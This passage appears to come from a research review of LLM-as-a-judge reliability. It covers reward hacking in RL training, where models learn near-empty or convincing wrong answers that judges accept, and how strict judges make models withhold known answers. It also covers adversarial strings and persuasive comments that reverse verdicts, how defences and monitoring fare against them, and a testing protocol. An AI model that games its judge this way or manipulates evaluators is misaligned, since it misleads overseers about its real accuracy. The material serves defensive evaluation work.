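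The design of these tests also contributes to the result. The challenger always argued against the judge's verdict, so whenever the judge was right, the challenger was defending a wrong answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a similar effect in different tests, where the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for correct verdicts as for wrong ones, largely because most of the added cues could only turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. In practice, people who appeal may be right more often than these challengers were, particularly if appealing takes money or effort. Appeals could then improve accuracy even if the judge were no better at assessing arguments.

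Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study appeal cases on which the human judges were divided. They argue that a legal judge has to be open to persuasion, because a hearing before someone who has already decided is not fair. But a judge who always sides with the better advocate is also a bad judge. Suttle and Lillis give the model arguments from stronger and weaker advocates. Since the cases have no agreed answer, they measure how far the model's decision depends on who argued each side instead of counting errors.

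## Models trained on a judge's verdicts

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train the model that wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a judge gives each answer a score, called the reward, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the factuality methods that Amatya and colleagues tested work this way.

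Training on a judge's verdicts is usually meant to make the model more accurate, and it works as long as the answers the judge accepts are mostly correct. But a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a correct one.

### How training finds a judge's errors

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the model answers eight times, the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, and each accepted answer scores 1 and each rejected answer 0. The method then reinforces an accepted answer in proportion to

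$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1 - q)}{8q}}$$

On an easy problem, the judge might accept six of the eight answers, and each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.54. On a hard problem, seven answers might fail, and the judge might mistakenly accept the eighth, a fragment with no solution. That fragment gets a weight of 2.5. The model becomes slightly more likely to write such fragments, which then earn more rewards. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the model needs no information about the judge beyond the scores.

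An error can spread this way only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply these two rates and call the result exposure. Suppose one kind of empty answer makes up 2% of a model's responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, the first is rewarded about 3.1 times per step and the second about 1.2 times, so the model should learn the first one sooner even though the judge rejects it more often.

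The researchers tested this by training a small model on math problems with seven judges. The untrained model almost never wrote empty answers (19 in 174,760 responses), so they first taught it to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at set rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model began to exploit the judge. The kind of answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, and three control runs without the taught empty answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which of a judge's errors a model exploits first, but not about how often this happens under ordinary conditions.

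A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether a model trained on its verdicts would exploit it. One judge, trained specifically to check math answers, was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. But it accepted two kinds of near-empty answer on more than 60% of problems. On hard problems, the model in training exploited this judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one of three.

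### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B to judge each answer against a reference answer. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its responses consisted of the same short heading, which introduced reasoning that never followed. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

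The group then gave various judges ten near-empty responses, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase for a solution. The judges had the reference answer, so accepting any of these was an error. The table shows each judge's false acceptance rate across five benchmarks and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | Kappa with people |
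|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Same, plus 20,000 solution openings | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people, yet it accepted two thirds of the near-empty responses. Zhao and colleagues report that punctuation alone misled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. In their detailed results, the 35% rate is for a blank space, and the highest rate for a visible punctuation mark is 24%.

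One proposed explanation for these false acceptances is that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. Leaving the question out of the judge's input should prevent this. On grade-school math, this change cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

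Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it as a wrong answer. They retrained a judge on these first sentences and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. None of the ten test responses appeared among the first sentences, but the retrained judge rejected nearly all of them and matched human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary answers, which alone cut the average rate at which the judge accepted the test responses from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the first sentences mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

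### Why a few tokens can tip a verdict

Ten responses chosen by hand can't show how many others would work. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected hundreds of short strings for each judge. A language model assigns these strings fairly high probability, unlike the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, so a model in training could plausibly write them.

Such strings can work because a yes/no verdict depends on very little. When a judge answers immediately, everything it has computed about the question, the reference and the answer affects the verdict through one list of a few thousand numbers, the model's internal state at that position. The score for "no" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the score for "yes" is another. Only the difference between them matters:

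$$F = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{yes}}) \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the internal state, the two $\mathbf{w}$ terms are the weights and $b$ is a constant. The verdict is no if $F$ is positive and yes if it is negative. If each verdict has only one token, the probability of yes is $1/(1 + e^F)$. Suppose a wrong answer gives $F = 1.2$, so the probability of yes is 23% and the judge rejects the answer. If a few added tokens lower $F$ by 1.5, the probability rises to 57% and the judge accepts it.

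Every token in the answer shifts the judge's internal state, even if it is irrelevant to the problem. In three judges, 40% to 60% of the variation in the shifts from successful strings lay along a single direction, and the average shift pointed more toward a yes verdict than a random shift would. But the researchers examined only successful strings, so this doesn't establish why those strings worked.

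For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string in the pool that reversed the verdict when it replaced the whole answer. This is a worst-case measure, because a question counts if any of several hundred strings succeeds. For Llama 3.3 70B on one math benchmark, the best single string worked on 33% of questions, while at least one of the 936 strings in the full pool worked on 99.9%. When the researchers instead added a string to the end of a wrong answer, the rates were 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialized math judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

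Retraining the judges on these strings made them less vulnerable, but for Omni-Judge this depended on how the strings were sampled. The researchers tested the retrained judges on strings found with other families of models. Omni-Judge was vulnerable on 30.4% of questions before retraining and 32.3% after retraining on strings sampled without regard to type. Giving equal weight to nine types of string reduced the rate to 10.0%, or 12.3% on 3,954 strings from a later search. For Qwen3-30B, sampling without regard to type was enough to reduce the rate from 98.3% to 0.4%, but it was 10.3% on the later strings.

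Li and colleagues also trained a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on verdicts from Qwen3-30B, using the judge both before and after it was retrained. Each run produced 8,000 responses to math problems, and the researchers counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on one benchmark and 3 of 10 on another, while no runs collapsed with the retrained judge. Empty responses made up 88% of the original judge's false acceptances, and their number fell from 11,594 to 74 after retraining, although the strings used to retrain the judge came from a search for other text. Even with the retrained judge, 2 of the 10 runs on the first benchmark ended with extremely short responses.

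Two other judges behaved in training nearly the opposite of how the string tests would suggest. General-Verifier had resisted the pool of strings on at least 96% of questions, but all five runs that used it collapsed. It writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and when a response broke off before giving an answer, it supplied one itself and approved the response. Omni-Judge had been fooled on nearly every math question in the tests, but training against it caused no collapse because the small model never wrote the strings that would have worked. Both results fit the idea of exposure, which is that a weakness matters in training only if the model's own responses trigger it.

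### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Training can also produce wrong answers that look like ordinary solutions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were well organized but had arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

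The new errors also misled judges that were not used in the training. A Llama judge's false acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. The rate rose from 44% to 55% even for a jury that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by having it answer without written reasoning. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap is smaller for a more accurate model. When the model reasoned step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was under 9 points. The judge's false acceptance rate also fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it committed to its own answer before using the candidate answer, but this depends on the judge being able to solve the problem.

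### How a judge's doubts spread

Training on false rejections can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied both kinds of error in 814 training runs with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering scored higher on average only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 new ones.

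The graders included an answer key, five open judges that didn't see the reference answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that saw the reference answer. The researchers also built artificial graders whose errors they controlled.

When a judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question but hardly changed on others. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

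Correct verdicts had just as little effect on answers to new questions. Whether the answer key, Sonnet or the judge with the reference graded the training answers, training corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. The trained models were also no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model was when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that no grader is available on a new question. The model can use only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about that kind of question.

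**Errors about one kind of question.** A lenient judge never teaches a model to abstain, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted only answers it rated at least about 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely. Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

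After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it could name before and that had not appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so training had not erased the knowledge.

Strictness alone caused part of this loss. When random rejections made Llama abstain about as often overall, it refused to answer roughly half of the questions about capitals of former states. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only how many of the twelve answers the grader rejected.

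| Former-state answers rejected in training | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

A repeat of the test used a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Rejecting the twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, though Llama abstained on only 6% to 8% of all new questions. This is the clearest evidence that a few verdicts can remove a whole category of answers.

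The trained model also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The corresponding refusal rates for the model trained on its verdicts were 89% and 5%.

A jury of five judges, deciding by majority vote, didn't help because the judges rejected the same answers. With the judges set to the same strictness, the trained Llama refused to answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had gotten right before training, and Qwen refused for 85%. A less strict jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, but the researchers didn't train a model with it.

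Strictness can also cause harm at settings a developer might reasonably choose. When judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama lost 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges, and 3% and 7% with the other two. The results varied widely between runs. Models trained with Sonnet refused none of these capitals, and neither did models trained with the normal setting of the judge that had the reference.

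An answer key can cause similar damage if it rejects too many correct answers. On one set of questions, the key wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, across all subjects. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question. Those four models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

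**Training without a judge.** Yue and Vance also rewarded each model for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 earlier attempts agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. These rewards required neither labels nor a judge, but on average they worked about as well as rewards based on the answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method worked less well for Qwen on one set of questions, where the model was often confidently wrong. Choosing the level of agreement therefore still requires some labeled answers.

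The researchers studied fairly small models on short factual questions, and used a penalty to keep the trained models close to the originals. They found a similar loss on a second kind of question, which asked what country a place is in. They couldn't test open-ended requests because the judges' rejections on those didn't cluster by category.

### What monitoring would reveal

Near-empty answers and lost categories both spread because a model can apply them to questions it hasn't seen. An empty answer fits any question, and a model can recognize a question about a former state from its wording. A judge's mistake about one particular answer doesn't give the model a similar pattern to reuse on other questions. In one run without the penalty, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge accepted it.

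Empty responses that the judge rewards are easy to spot by reading them. They also show up as a sudden fall in length or a rise in identical replies. The judge's score doesn't reveal the problem, because it goes up. A quick reading would miss the convincing errors Zhou describes, so finding them requires a sample of questions with known answers that the judge never sees and that aren't used in training. If the judge's acceptance rate rises but accuracy on the sample doesn't, the model is learning the judge's errors.

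Developers can also look for this problem before training. Lyu and colleagues estimated exposure from 4,000 responses, about 5% of what one run produces, and a test of the judge on each pattern in a list of suspicious ones. This check covers only the listed patterns and predicts only which one will spread first. In several runs, the first pattern was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more often, so the check needs to be repeated as the model changes.

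A model that had inherited a judge's doubt would pass most of these checks, because "I don't know" is a legitimate reply and the answers it still gives are mostly right. Checking it against a hidden answer key would show that a strict judge had made it abstain too often, but not that the refusals were concentrated in one category. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges declined to answer 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections. To find which answers were lost, a developer has to sort the refusals by kind of question and compare them with what the model answered correctly before training. The developer can then block "I don't know" to see whether the model still has those answers.

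Yue and Vance also recommend a check before training, which is to collect the answers that the model gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. For Llama, this count predicted fairly well which kinds it would refuse after training with the strictest judges, but hardly at all with more lenient ones. The categories have to be narrow. Among ten kinds of question, capitals had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%, because most of the training questions about capitals concerned familiar countries.

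## Defences and how well they hold

The easiest way to protect a judge is to change its instructions. A developer can warn the judge that outsiders' comments are unverified opinions, mark where the comments begin and end, or repeat the task after them. Wang and colleagues tried these defences on Jev, the decision model whose correct verdicts they had reversed with comments that add no facts. They first replayed the 75 successful attacks against each defence. Then they ran the attack again with the defence in place, so that the software writing the comments could search for ones that still worked.

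| Change to the prompt | Replayed attacks blocked | Verdicts reversed by new attacks, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the comments | 55% | 20 and 14 of 59 |
| Markers around the comments | 57% | 20 and 14 of 59 |
| A marker in place of every space in the comments | 49% | 21 and 16 of 60 |
| Task repeated after the comments | 41% | 21 and 13 of 59 |

The defences reduced the success of new attacks by only 24% to 38%. For three of the four defences, that is about half the protection seen in the replay. They did little harm to ordinary verdicts. Jev answered 214 to 220 of 300 questions correctly with them and 219 without. The defences worked less well on five smaller models. The warning stopped 2 of 57 attacks on one model, and the defence that worked best on three of the models worked worst on a fourth.

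Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, using RobustJudge, software that covers 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 judges. With the small open model Openchat-3.5 as the judge, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence and 61% to 63% of the time with a warning, markers or a repeated task. Retokenization, which splits the answer's words into unusual pieces before the judge processes them, cut the rate to 17%. But an attack that combined several techniques still worked every time, and retokenization may also distort verdicts on ordinary answers.

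This ranking depends on how the researchers define success. They count an attack as successful if the judge's score changes more favorably than an automatic measure of the text's quality does. Without that adjustment, the average score rose by 0.7 points out of 10 with retokenization and fell by 2.0 to 2.5 points with the other three defenses, so it is unclear which defense protected the judge best.

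The judge's basic instructions may matter more than any warning added to them. The same attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 0%, 7% or 73% of the time, depending on which of three widely used sets of instructions the model was given. Li and colleagues then adjusted a set of instructions piece by piece to resist that attack on one translation task. With the new instructions, the average success rate of three attacks on Mistral-7B was 17.5%, against 40% to 62% with the older sets. For Openchat-3.5, the judge they had used when adjusting the instructions, two of the older sets still did slightly better.

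A commercial judge from Alibaba, PAI-Judge, resisted the standard attacks in the same study, but a combination of two techniques changed its scores.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** Some defences screen answers before the judge grades them. Perplexity filters flag text that a language model assigns a low probability. In the RobustJudge tests, two such filters were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the published rates imply that they flagged more than half of the ordinary answers. A language model told to look for manipulation was right 66% of the time and flagged a third of the ordinary answers.

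*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) cites better results for a perplexity filter against short stock phrases, with an F1 of 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 would mean catching every attack without a false alarm. These phrases are easier to detect than a fluent argument because they are often odd sequences of words. The survey screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. It classes only three as work on defence, and none of those is about protecting a judge from manipulation.

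### Letting only trusted sources change a verdict

All these defences depend on a model reading the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues propose a rule, the Provenance Gate, that avoids this. An application using it decides in advance which sources may change the facts of a case. A verdict may then change only if the judge reaches the new verdict without seeing text from any other source.

In the example of the late cake, the judge decides from the record that a delivery at 3:40 was too late. An outsider then comments that "on time" allows for some delay, and the judge switches its verdict to "on time". Before accepting the new verdict, the software removes the comment and runs the judge again. The verdict returns to "late", so the software keeps it and reports the attempted change. If the bakery, a trusted source, had added that the customer moved the delivery to 4:00, the verdict would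 still be "on time" without the outsider's comment, and the software would accept the change.

The software always checks the verdict based on trusted text alone, because an attacker could exploit a check that ran only when the verdict changed. Suppose the bakery's correction and an outsider's misleading comment arrive together. The correction should change the verdict from "late" to "on time", but the comment keeps it at "late", so the check would not run. Always checking takes at most one extra call to the judge, and none if no trusted source has added anything.

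Trusted sources can also change the rule, for example by reinterpreting "on time" instead of reporting a new delivery time. In the same extra call, the software asks the judge whether any trusted entry does this. If the verdict has changed and the judge doesn't clearly answer no, a person reviews the case.

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev, which follows almost entirely from its design. The attacks contained no trusted additions, so the gate kept the earlier verdict in 74 cases and sent one borderline case to a person. A more informative test is whether legitimate changes still get through. Wang and colleagues tested this on 18 records, each with one trusted change of fact, along with 42 untrusted variants. The gate reduced the share of untrusted variants that Jev followed from 11.9% to zero and held back none of the trusted changes. On one small model, kev-0.8B, it held back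 45.5% of the trusted changes, because that model often misclassified a new fact as a new rule.

The guarantee holds only if the application labels every source correctly and the judge returns the same verdict for the same input. Anyone who can add unlabelled text to the case record, or who controls a trusted source, can get around it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a related weakness in the grading criteria. In one study, small edits to the criteria lowered a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% while its benchmark results stayed good.

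The gate also keeps wrong verdicts in place, because an outsider's true correction has to wait for an authorized reviewer. It therefore suits applications that have reviewers and can tolerate the delay.

The rule can't help when the untrusted text is the thing being judged. A judge has to read a student's solution to grade it, and has to read a manuscript to review it, even if the manuscript contains a hidden order to praise it. At most, the software can remove text that the verdict doesn't require, such as the explanation attached to a short factual answer. In tests by Cai and colleagues, judges caught more wrong answers when they weren't shown explanations, but they also rejected more correct ones. In a proof or an essay, the explanation is part of what the judge must assess, so the software can't remove it.

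### Juries and shared errors

A jury can outperform its members if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Judges' errors, however, tend to fall on the same items. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

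$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right) \qquad \beta = (1 - p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between votes. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the votes become independent, and as it approaches 1, all the votes on an item become the same. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.7, the majority of three votes is right 80.5% of the time, only 0.5 percentage points more often than a single vote.

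On a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs of answers, the researchers measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated runs of the same MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions of the jury's accuracy that included this correlation were typically within one percentage point, while those that assumed independent votes were typically off by about eight. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. That model is a poor candidate for a jury anyway, because it was wrong more than half the time. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent either.

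Juries seem to do better against deliberate attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers evaded individual defenses 32% to 67% of the time. Juries of seven models with different architectures cut the attackers' success rate to as low as 10% to 19%. This may be because an attack can exploit a weakness of one model, whereas a hard question is hard for every judge. But attacks on one open model also worked on another 50% to 63% of the time. A jury may also help much less against convincing wrong answers like those in Zhou's training experiment.

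**Debate between judges.** Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds. When a very weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points from the first round to the final verdict. The software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't save the replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A somewhat better Qwen3 model gained 24 points by debating GLM-5.1, and the pair reached 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate was no better than using GLM-5.1 by itself.

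### Escalating uncertain verdicts

A jury costs the same for every item, even the easy ones. Escalation uses an expensive judge or a person only when a cheaper judge is unsure. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 as the expensive one. Jev compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the software averaged the probabilities. If Jev's confidence reached a threshold, its verdict was final. Otherwise, GPT-6 decided without seeing Jev's verdict.

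| Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Jev alone | Jev with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 from a general benchmark | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| 270 from a harder benchmark | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| 570 in a live test on new tasks | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

Across the first two rows, escalation was 93.4% accurate and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone, which was 92.5% accurate. Escalation can beat the stronger judge because the two judges make some different mistakes. It saved much less on the harder pairs because Jev's confidence was often low.

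The threshold has to suit the task. For the live test, the researchers set it using 100 labeled pairs from each of the two new tasks. For every candidate threshold, they gave a pair a score $d$ of 1 if escalation was right and GPT-6 wrong, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 otherwise. They then chose the lowest threshold that satisfied

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \geq -0.02$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average score, $s$ its standard deviation across pairs and $n$ the number of pairs. The left side is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy, so the rule aims to lose no more than two percentage points. On one task, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the labeled pairs, but the cautious estimate was a loss of 4.3 points. The rule chose 0.95 instead.

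Escalating uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge works only if the cheap judge is unsure when it is wrong. When the correct answer was the more elaborately written one, Jev was wrong in 1.5% of the verdicts it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, it was wrong in 7.9% of them. The stronger judge can also make the same mistakes. GPT-6 made 15 of Jev's 75 mistakes on the harder benchmark.

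On general prose without a reference answer, there was no good judge to escalate to. Jev agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time despite an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 agreed 56.0% of the time despite an average confidence of 0.96.

Wang and colleagues tested sending Jev's low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer as a defence against manipulation. This stopped 64% of the replayed attacks, more than any change to the prompt did. New attacks still reversed 13 of 60 verdicts, down from 21. The attack uses the judge's probabilities to choose its comments, so it can keep searching until the judge gives a wrong verdict with high confidence. The defence also sent reviewers 26% of the correct verdicts that Jev had given before any attack. For an application with thousands of verdicts a day, that could be more work than its reviewers can handle.

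### Judges that search and calculate

Tools let a judge check an answer instead of relying on what it learned in training. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave a judge a fact-checking tool based on SAFE and two tools that run code, one to check programs and one to check arithmetic. A language model first selects the tools that suit the answers. If none do, the ordinary judge evaluates the answers.

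GPT-4o judged pairs of long factual answers in which one answer had errors added to it. With minimal instructions, it chose the better answer 63% of the time without the fact checker and 81% with it. More detailed instructions, which also told it to write its own answer first, raised accuracy to 78% without any tool, and the fact checker then added only two points. Better instructions gave most of the gain and took far less computation. On the coding and math tasks, the tools helped in many cases but not all.

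The system doesn't verify the web pages it finds, and a language model must still interpret them. Planted pages misled research agents in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and similar pages could mislead this judge too. Arithmetic is harder to manipulate. If the judge runs 17 × 24, the result is 408 regardless of how confidently the student defends 398. But the judge must still choose the right calculation, which is harder for a question about hundreds of solar cell papers than for a multiplication.

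### Grading against a false reference

Some manipulated answers pass no matter what the correct answer is. To detect them, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, have a judge grade each answer twice, first against the real reference answer and then against an unrelated false one, such as "Penguin" for a question about a city. A correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If an answer passes both times, the software flags it as an attack.

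For each of 600 questions, the researchers prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, which was the question slightly reworded. With ordinary grading, four OpenAI judges accepted between 61.8% and 99.8% of the attacks. With the second grading, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o1 classified 96% to 99% of all the answers correctly. GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 600 correct answers as attacks, while o1 flagged none. The method failed with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted most answers under either reference and flagged 375 of the correct ones as attacks.

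The instructions probably explain part of both results. The ordinary instructions told the judge to accept an answer that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. The instructions for the second grading told it to accept a rephrased question, so they were well suited to catching this particular attack. Liu and colleagues didn't test near-empty answers, which would be a natural next test because they also have nothing to do with the reference.

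The check can't catch every wrong answer that gets past the first grading. Suppose the correct city is Salt Lake City and the judge accepts a persuasive argument for Denver. If the judge then rejects the same answer when the reference is "Penguin", the software records Denver as correct. The method also needs a reference answer and doubles the number of gradings.

### How to test a judge

No single study covers all these weaknesses, but the studies' methods can be combined into a test to run before relying on a judge. The test should use the same model, instructions and software as the finished system.

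1. **Grade known answers.** Collect at least 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones from the actual task, with labels from careful annotators or computed results. Use mistakes that real systems have made, because they may be more convincing than invented ones. Measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Even if the judge accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its true false acceptance rate could be about 3%.

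2. **Reword the same answers.** Make one change at a time without altering the facts in the answer. For example, use a more confident tone, add padding, attach a plausible explanation or claim that an expert has checked the answer. Include a version with a neutral sentence to show how much any added text matters. Change the correct answers in the same ways, since a judge may become more lenient toward everything. For comparisons, also swap the order of the answers. The newest MiniMax model in the study by Yang and colleagues changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they did this.

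3. **Submit near-empty answers.** Try blank replies, isolated punctuation, headings with no solution and reworded questions. Every acceptance is an error, and even a rare one can matter if developers plan to train a model on the verdicts.

4. **Challenge the verdicts.** Argue against both correct and wrong verdicts, and include a neutral request to reconsider. Count how many correct verdicts the judge gives up and how many wrong ones it corrects.

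5. **Let the challenger adapt.** Have another model revise the misleading text after seeing the judge's verdicts, with any defenses switched on. Replaying old attacks alone can make a defense look about twice as effective as it is.

6. **Report each kind of text separately.** Suppose a judge accepts 5% of plain wrong answers, 15% of those with explanations and 70% of near-empty ones. The average is 30%, which describes none of them. Give separate rates for each system as well, with the number of items behind each rate. State how many replies the software couldn't read and how it counted them. For a jury, report the correlation between votes as well as the number of judges.

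Developers should keep the test items out of training and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. They can also run it with and without each defence and count the correct answers that the defence rejects or sends to a person. A filter that stops most attacks may be a poor choice if it flags a third of correct answers.
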